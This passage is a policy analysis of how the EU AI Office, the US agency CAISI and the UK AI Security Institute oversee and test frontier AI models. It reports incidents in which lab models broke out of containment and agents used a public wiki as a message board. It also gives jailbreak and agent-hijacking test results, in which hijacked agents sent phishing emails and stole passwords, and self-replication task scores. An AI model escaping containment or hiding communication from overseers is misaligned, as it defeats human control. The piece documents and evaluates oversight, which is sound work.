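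Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information, which might include the technical documentation, the Model Report or the records behind an evaluation. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. The Act's article on fines doesn't mention a second request.

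Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The provider must give access through an application programming interface (API), which lets testers send inputs and read outputs, or through other technical means, including source code. This wording seems broad enough to cover a version of the model without its safeguards, but no court has yet ruled on its scope.

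Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so its power to order safer behaviour depends on its ability to test. It can also begin with a structured dialogue. If the provider offers commitments then, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

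Article 101 deals with fines, and commentators disagree about the maximum for a provider that refuses information or access. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, gives only one maximum: 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently

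- breaks the relevant rules of the Act
- ignores a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93
- refuses access for an evaluation under Article 92.

The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and does not apply here. If refusing access carried a third of the penalty for breaking the rules, a provider with something serious to conceal might find it cheaper to refuse. Because the same maximum applies to both, the provider has less to gain by refusing.

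The €15 million figure is the higher of the two for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a hearing. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first four months of enforcement

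By early December 2026 the AI Office had publicly used only one of these powers, the request for information.

| Power | Public use since 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | First requests on 24 August; further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | None |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | None |
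| Fine (Article 101) | None |

The technical compliance dialogues continue alongside the formal requests, and the European Commission calls them its "first tool of choice". The public can't easily judge them, because the changes a provider agrees to in these meetings usually stay private.

The AI Office sent the first requests three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, did not find them simple. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside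 evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Some providers got no request because the AI Office had already been in close contact with them. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, also reports that the requests went mainly to companies not in informal talks with the office. A provider that cooperates can therefore expect fewer formal demands, at least until a problem arises.

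In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents at both companies, even though both had signed the Code. The scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and afterwards contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model broke out of containment, say whether any of these affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

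Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Another case involves the reporting duty. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen points out that, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. If it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code gave OpenAI five days to report it. Without the date of the report, nobody outside the Commission and the company can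 tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The Commission has not described this testing as an evaluation under Article 92, so it doesn't show that the AI Office can carry one out.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise GPAI models alone, according to Christoph. Even if every new post went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people, and they also have other work. The Digital Omnibus has since given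 the office many AI systems to supervise as well as models.

Defenders of the Act reply that few companies build frontier models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wants the office to concentrate its staff on those companies rather than wait for a major incident. The office can also call on the scientific panel, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing. The office has less work to do because the law requires providers to run the evaluations and write the reports.

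Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, warned EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results. A small team can send questions and read the answers, but checking an evaluation requires people who can repeat the test, with computing power and weeks of access. The staff shortage therefore most affects testing, which orders to reduce systemic risk depend on. The reply about concentrating staff is convincing for information requests but much less convincing for testing.

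A small office might also avoid confrontation, particularly with American companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Researchers and civil-society groups have urged the Commission to use its powers anyway. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules.

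The best precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Commission also enforces directly against the largest online platforms. Their duties began in August 2023, and Christoph recounts that within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they persuaded platforms to take the law seriously. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved about as fast.

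The DSA's later history is less encouraging. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and did not impose its first DSA fine, €120 million on the same company, until December 2025. In two years, a frontier AI provider might have replaced the model under investigation several times. The DSA team also had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. The precedent gives good reason to expect early investigations, but not quick decisions. If a model is dangerous now, binding commitments under Article 93 would help more than a fine two years later.

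### Legal uncertainty and the cost to European companies

Meta's complaint about uncertainty applies to the Act as well as the Code. Important words in Article 55, such as "state of the art", have no fixed meaning. Because the Code creates no presumption of compliance, a company could follow it fully and still lose a case.

The Commission lets providers reduce the risk by following the Code, asking questions in the compliance dialogues, or offering commitments that settle a case. Harmonised standards should eventually provide the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks. The vagueness also helps the rules keep up with the models. If lawmakers had written a list of tests into the Act in 2024, providers might now be running benchmarks that every frontier model passes easily. This flexibility leaves some uncertainty, which the AI Office could reduce by publishing more of what it tells individual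 providers. At present, only those providers learn what it considers adequate.

In July 2025 more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause key parts of the Act for two years. They argued that the rules were unclear and would hurt Europe's ability to compete. The Omnibus later delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for GPAI models.

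The cost argument against the GPAI duties is weaker than it first appears. The expensive requirements apply to models with systemic risk, and most companies that build them are American or Chinese. A European company that builds a product on someone else's model usually has no duties as a model provider, and gains a right to information about the model's limits. Mistral, which has more reason than most European companies to worry about the cost, signed the whole Code a few weeks after asking for the pause.

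Small European technology companies have even complained of too little action. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents them, criticised Europe's "silence", Soares reports. The open letter to EU leaders also argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies. But neither the complaint nor the letter measures what compliance costs. The cost could be considerable for a young European developer with a model just over the threshold. Its safety team would have to do much the same work as Google's, and it could be fined up to €15 million even if it had almost no revenue.

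### Models that cause harm before release

The most serious problem with the Act is that its duties begin with a model's release in the EU, but the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing. The lawyers Constantin cites think the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

Zhang Ying makes the same criticism in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary published by Huxiu. Zhang argues that lawmakers had a finished, static product in mind, but a model can now do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. According to Zhang, OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications between models during tests in May but let the training continue. A regulator that first hears about a model when it goes on sale would miss anything that happened during training and testing.

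Commissioner Virkkunen disagrees, and said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a more specific argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission has some support for this view. Under its guidelines, a model's life starts with the large pre-training run, so a provider that releases a model should have been managing its risks since then. Signatories to the Code agree to test models during training and not to continue developing a model whose risks are unacceptable. The duty to notify also begins before release. A provider that already has a similar model on the market must assess that model's risks, and an escape in the laboratory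 is relevant evidence for that assessment.

These arguments are strongest for a model that the developer later sells in the EU, and very weak for one that it never releases. A developer might keep its strongest model for internal use, for example to write code and run experiments for the next model. That model could be more dangerous than anything on sale, yet the developer would have no clear duty under Article 55 to evaluate it or report what it did. The company could argue that research falls outside the internal uses that the guidelines cover.

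The Commission can try to close part of this gap by interpretation, and a case against OpenAI or Anthropic would test how far the courts would let it go. To close the rest, lawmakers would probably have to change what triggers the duties. Some American states have begun to do this. Zhang notes that Illinois's new law on frontier AI covers companies that develop models as well as those that deploy them, and that state laws are starting to regulate internal use through risk assessments and annual outside audits. But in those states, the main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys the model.

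## The case for a national testing agency working by agreement

Most of a provider's EU duties begin when its model goes on the market, so the AI Office may learn little about a model that the developer keeps for itself. CAISI, the US government's testing body, cannot demand access to any model, but developers have let it test their models voluntarily. On 5 May 2026 it reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The AI Office can demand access but had not publicly evaluated any model by early December.

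This is the best evidence for the American approach, in which a national agency tests models with their developers' agreement. But the count needs some caution, because CAISI's announcement doesn't separate long studies of unreleased models from quick benchmark runs on models that anyone could buy or download. It also doesn't give the agency's staff or budget, so a reader can't tell how much work went into each evaluation.

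### Measurement without a licence

When the White House announced a new agreement with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On this view, the government needs to know what frontier models can do, but it doesn't need to decide whether a company may sell one. Under a licensing system, every release would have to wait for an official's approval, and a mistaken refusal could set American developers back months in their competition with China.

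Supporters also want developers to deal with one office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's primary contact in the federal government for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI. Without such an office, the agencies that handle intelligence, weapons, disease and network security might each approach the developer of a new model with their own requests and tests.

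The agency concentrates on national security risks that a test can demonstrate, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Government has an advantage in this work because a tester must know the right answer to judge what a model says about a weapon, and much of that knowledge is secret. A private evaluator can't easily hire someone who is free to use it.

Another argument is that developers will be more open with an agency that can't punish them. Under the AI Act, a document that a provider hands over could later support a large fine, while a developer that shows CAISI a weakness risks only a request to fix it. This argument is plausible, and may help explain why companies give CAISI versions of their models without the usual protections. But because CAISI can't punish developers, they are also free to ignore its findings.

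Finally, requiring American companies to get a licence would do nothing about a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. CAISI can at least test such a model and tell American companies and agencies what capabilities it gives attackers.

### How the agency grew

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, and a month later President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess how American and "adversary" systems compare, how widely people use foreign ones, and whether those systems have security flaws or spread foreign propaganda.

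On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two agreements from 2024, which now reflect Trump administration priorities, according to MeriTalk. CAISI had now announced agreements with five of the largest American developers without a new law.

CAISI also has a role in government purchasing. Its parent agency, NIST, lists a memorandum on evaluating AI during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. A government that is a large customer can refuse to buy untested models, which could put pressure on developers to have their models tested even without a licensing law.

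The same flexibility makes the agency easy to change. A commerce secretary gave CAISI its mission, and its latest name followed from a presidential order. A later secretary could rewrite the mission or end the agreements. A law that established CAISI and fixed its tasks and funding would make such changes harder, even if testing stayed voluntary. People who argue about "putting CAISI on a statutory footing" sometimes confuse whether a law should establish the agency with whether it should make testing mandatory.

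### What the agreements cover, and what stays private

The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do other research with the developers. Developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part in the evaluations. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies who give it regular feedback.

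The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are secure facilities and networks where staff can work with secret information. Testers there can ask a model questions that would themselves reveal secrets if sent over an ordinary connection.

CAISI says much less about the terms. Its announcement does not explain how long it gets with a model before release, whether a developer can withdraw during a test, or what happens after a bad result. It mentions only "voluntary product improvements". It also does not name the models covered by the 40 evaluations.

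Some of this secrecy is sensible. If CAISI published a way around a model's safeguards before the developer had fixed the flaw, it would help criminals. But CAISI could reveal that it had tested a particular model for cyber risk before release, and that the developer had made changes, without helping anyone attack the model. The agency set a precedent in late 2024 when it announced its joint tests with the British institute.

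### The published evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published far more detail about Chinese models. Its first large evaluation, on 30 September 2025, covered three models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

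CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. The differences in security were larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

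The evaluation went beyond safety. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, and noted that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Lutnick drew the political conclusion that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

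In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro became the most capable Chinese model in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5.

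CAISI next assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. Some of the scores, in per cent, show where the Chinese models were behind.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
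|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known software flaws) | 21.4 | not reported | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (capture-the-flag tasks) | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
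| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The models score almost the same on mathematics and science questions. On the last benchmark, GLM-5.2 even scores higher than Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, though the difference is within the margin of error. The American models lead in long software tasks and in attacks, the abilities that worry governments most.

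GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results in CAISI's tests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI had it build working attacks as an agent, without stating a bad purpose, it never refused in any of ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were accurate, so the result shows how readily the model answers, not how useful its answers would be. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a great improvement on CAISI's results for DeepSeek the year before.

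CAISI treats these safeguard results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can alter its parameters so that it stops refusing, and CAISI didn't test altered versions.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and its weights about two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and ranked the model as the most cyber-capable with open weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

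Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for its GLM-5.3, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The GLM-5.3 score is two and a half times what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2 about five weeks earlier. Part of the rise could come from a different test setup, which is a good reason to have one tester for both GLM models. Anthropic and Z.ai also compete for customers, so a buyer has more reason to trust a government agency's ranking than either company's.

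These assessments come too late to prevent anything. Twenty-two days after GLM-5.2 was released, CAISI finished testing it, and published the findings nine days later, when anyone who wanted the model could already have obtained it. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly ran a preliminary test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and the results appeared a few days before the weights were due to be released. Even then, CAISI could do no more than warn people who defend computer networks.

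### How CAISI turns scores into months

The claim that a model is "eight months behind" needs some explanation, because politicians will quote it without the method. CAISI borrows the method from the study of school exams, where it is called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

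p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 or 16 benchmarks. It then converts ability to a scale on which every extra 400 points makes the odds of solving a task ten times higher, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

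On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task should be 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI expresses the lag in months by plotting the best American and Chinese models by release date and looking at how much earlier the American ones reached the same level.

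The formula gives each model a single ability score for all subjects, which doesn't fit the Chinese models very well. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scores less than half as much on the capture-the-flag tasks. An average lag of eight months doesn't show this difference. The average also depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI counts mathematics, science, software, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning equally, but someone concerned mostly about cyberattacks would give cybersecurity more weight. CAISI partly addresses this problem by fitting a separate scale for cybersecurity.

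DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with models that were two months old, not eight. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on. Outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private. But V4 Pro also did worse than Opus 4.6 on an abstract reasoning test owned by an independent foundation (46% against 63%), so the lag doesn't come only from CAISI's own tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

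The limit on computing budget is a remaining weakness. CAISI allowed each agent up to a million tokens per task in PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, counting most input tokens at a reduced rate. Newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget, so this limit may understate the American lead.

### Foreign models in public, American models in private

An agency looks more like a trade promoter than a safety tester when it publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but keeps its findings on unreleased American ones private. Lutnick's comments on DeepSeek strengthened that impression, because readers who see "American AI dominates" at the top of a government evaluation are unlikely to expect the next one to embarrass an American company.

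CAISI's later assessments are drier and include results that favour China. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the 2025 finding on cost. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. Its use of that prompt suggests that CAISI was not trying to make the model fail. The assessments also give scores for American models, including some with part of their safeguards switched off, so the public learns how well those models can build attacks.

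The public doesn't get an assessment in which the American model is the subject. CAISI reports the American safeguards as a standard that the Chinese ones fail to meet, and doesn't report where the American safeguards fail. It also tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run around them, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, as it would be if someone ran it on their own computers. This is the right comparison for judging what a criminal could do after downloading the model, but a poor guide for a company that uses Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test.

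The difference has a practical reason. CAISI can test an open-weight model without its developer's agreement. Its access to unreleased models depends partly on discretion, because a developer that expected to read about its failures in the press might stop providing those models.

A legal right of access would remove that reason for discretion, but it would not guarantee publication. Much of what providers and the AI Office share with each other also stays private. Congress or the commerce secretary could ask CAISI for partial disclosure, such as a short public notice after each major American release covering the areas tested and whether the developer fixed the problems CAISI found.

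### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House took a more direct part in AI safety on 29 September 2026, when President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, and they are not the same companies that have agreements with CAISI.

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI, announced by May 2026 | Signed the Accord |
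|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes, through Google DeepMind | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Meta | None announced | Yes |
| Nvidia | None announced | Yes |

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Internal controls are a company's own procedures for preventing and catching mistakes, such as requiring two people to approve a model's release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

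These commitments concern how a company runs itself, whereas CAISI measures what a model can do. CAISI could give a board that oversees safety the reliable test results it needs, and good internal controls would help ensure that somebody acts on them. But a company could meet all of these commitments with ordinary tests run by its own staff.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Force is to put the Accord into practice under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes rules for its members and enforces them. American stockbrokers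 have one, which works under a government regulator with legal powers. An AI version without such a regulator would rely on its members' willingness to accept its decisions.

The first deadlines were set on 3 December. The six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). How demanding those standards are will show whether the Accord adds anything to what companies were already doing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House has also considered giving the agreement legal force. That would be a large change for an administration that prefers cooperation to regulation.

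### Whether CAISI has gained or lost

None of this abolishes CAISI or ends its agreements. The agency has kept publishing under its new name, including draft guidance on uplift studies. But the renaming gave it no power to demand a model, and the Accord's main commitments don't depend on CAISI's tests.

Meanwhile, decisions have moved closer to the president. The White House, rather than CAISI, wrote the framework for testing new models under the executive order of June 2026. The Director of National Intelligence, rather than the Commerce Department, leads the work on the Accord. In mid-October Reuters reported that CAISI officials were to move to the White House. If they bring their expertise to the officials who make decisions, CAISI's findings may carry more weight. But the agency could also lose some of its best people, and the agreements don't guarantee it a budget to replace them.

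On the evidence so far, CAISI still evaluates models but now shares the rest of its role with the White House and the intelligence leadership. There is a case for sharing it, because CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, while an intelligence director can draw on secret information about who is trying to steal or misuse a model. But the arrangement has weakened the promise of one contact for industry. A developer such as Anthropic now deals with CAISI about tests, the Force about internal controls, and the White House about who may use its strongest models.

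Testers in the White House may also have less scientific independence. NIST has long been known for careful measurement and is somewhat removed from day-to-day politics. White House testers work for people who have publicly promised that American AI will win, and who may not want to hear in the week of a major release that the model is dangerous.

### How voluntary the tests are

Anthropic's Mythos Preview can build complete cyberattacks on its own, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. Access through either programme is valuable because a company can repair its own systems before attackers get an equally capable model.

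At first the developers chose who was on the lists. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the Trump administration had taken over the decision under a programme called Gold Eagle (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources, two people familiar with the matter, disputed this.

Two anonymous sources aren't enough to establish how much pressure the White House applied. Government involvement is also easy to defend in this case, since officials may know that a potential partner has links to a hostile state or that foreign hackers are already in its network. But if a developer needs the government's approval to supply its customers, it has a strong reason to agree to whatever else the government asks, including tests, even if nobody threatens it.

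The tests are legally voluntary. The June order doesn't require a licence, and a developer that refuses CAISI pays no fine. But "voluntary" is a poor description of a request from an office that can also hold up a release. Such a request has some of the force of a law without the protections. The European Commission, by contrast, has to justify its demands, and a court can overturn its fines. The White House had still not published its testing framework by 10 September, so a company that disliked a decision could not check it against the rules.

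This kind of pressure also affects developers unevenly. It is strongest on those that want to sell to the government or release a dangerous model to a few partners, and weak on those that keep their best model for internal research. It doesn't affect Z.ai at all.

CAISI's early evaluations are better evidence that agreement alone is enough than those it has done since the summer. It had completed its first 40 by early May, before the June order and the reports about partner lists. Developers may have had other reasons to please the government, such as contracts, but they gave CAISI access without the pressure that CNBC described. A developer that gives access now may be doing so out of concern for its next release.

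## The case for a state research institute

The White House can impose consequences on a developer that refuses to work with CAISI. The British government has less leverage, because American companies build most of the models it wants to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore has to give developers a reason to cooperate. It offers them a skilled team that looks for faults in their models, reports them privately and can't fine anyone for them.

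A government without its own testers has to take a developer's word for how dangerous a new model is, and the developer may exaggerate the danger to attract attention or play it down to avoid new rules. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI was "building scientific capability inside government". Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that she loses sleep over how fast the technology moves compared with governments. A research team can write a new test in months, but the EU could not enforce its duties for model providers until two years after the AI Act entered into force.

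AISI leaves rulemaking to others. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need, and proposed to develop them with industry.

### A research body inside a ministry

The Star traces the institute to a meeting in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it depends on ministers for its money and remit.

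The UK AI Security Institute says it is designed "like a startup in the government". It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and now calls itself the world's largest government team researching AI safety and security. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director. By November 2026, its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

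AISI's exact share of public money is hard to work out. In November 2026 the government announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It did not say how much of the new money was for testing. AISI also gives grants. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had raised £27 million from AISI and its partners by February 2026.

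Staff can cost more than computing when an institute tests a model. In AISI's hardest cyber test so far, a typical successful run used between $168 and $429 of model time, so a dozen such runs cost a few thousand dollars. The institute also has to pay the people who spend months building the test and interpreting the result, and AI companies pay such people more than the civil service does.

Developers give AISI access under voluntary agreements. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, whose memoranda of understanding with the British government all include a commitment to work with the institute. Google DeepMind has a separate research partnership with AISI that covers shared data and joint publications. Microsoft reached an agreement with AISI on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced one with the company. A memorandum of understanding records what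 both sides intend to do, and a government can't normally take a company to court for breaking one.

### How one evaluation runs

The developer first gives AISI access through an API to a "checkpoint", a saved version of the model, sometimes before release. The checkpoint may have different safeguards from the public version. Testing the safeguards themselves requires more than this, so in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also supplied tools they had not made public and details of how their protections worked, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

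The testers then decide how much effort to put into elicitation. In one cyber study, they spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model, using a separate set of practice tasks. The model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points, and the improved setup needed about 13% as much text processing as the old one to solve a quarter of the tasks. UK AISI can't do this for every model. It often can't train a model further and doesn't always give models as much computation as possible, so it warns that its results may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

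Next the model attempts each task, usually ten times. AISI calculates the success rate on each task and averages these rates over all tasks. It estimates the uncertainty of the average with the formula

standard error = s / √n

where *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates and *n* is the number of tasks. Suppose there are 50 tasks and *s* is 0.4. The standard error is then about 5.7 percentage points, so a three-point difference between two models would mean little. Running each task 100 times instead of ten would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. A tester who wants a more precise result has to write more of them.

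After testing a model, AISI gives the developer its findings in private and works with the company on any faults. It also briefs ministers, other departments and the security services. It may publish a post that names the model, include the model anonymously in a wider report, or publish nothing. AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks because they could help someone misuse a model.

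### Two years of results

In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 models. The report covers much more than the biology and chemistry questions on which models surpassed human experts.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
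| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on another system released six months later |

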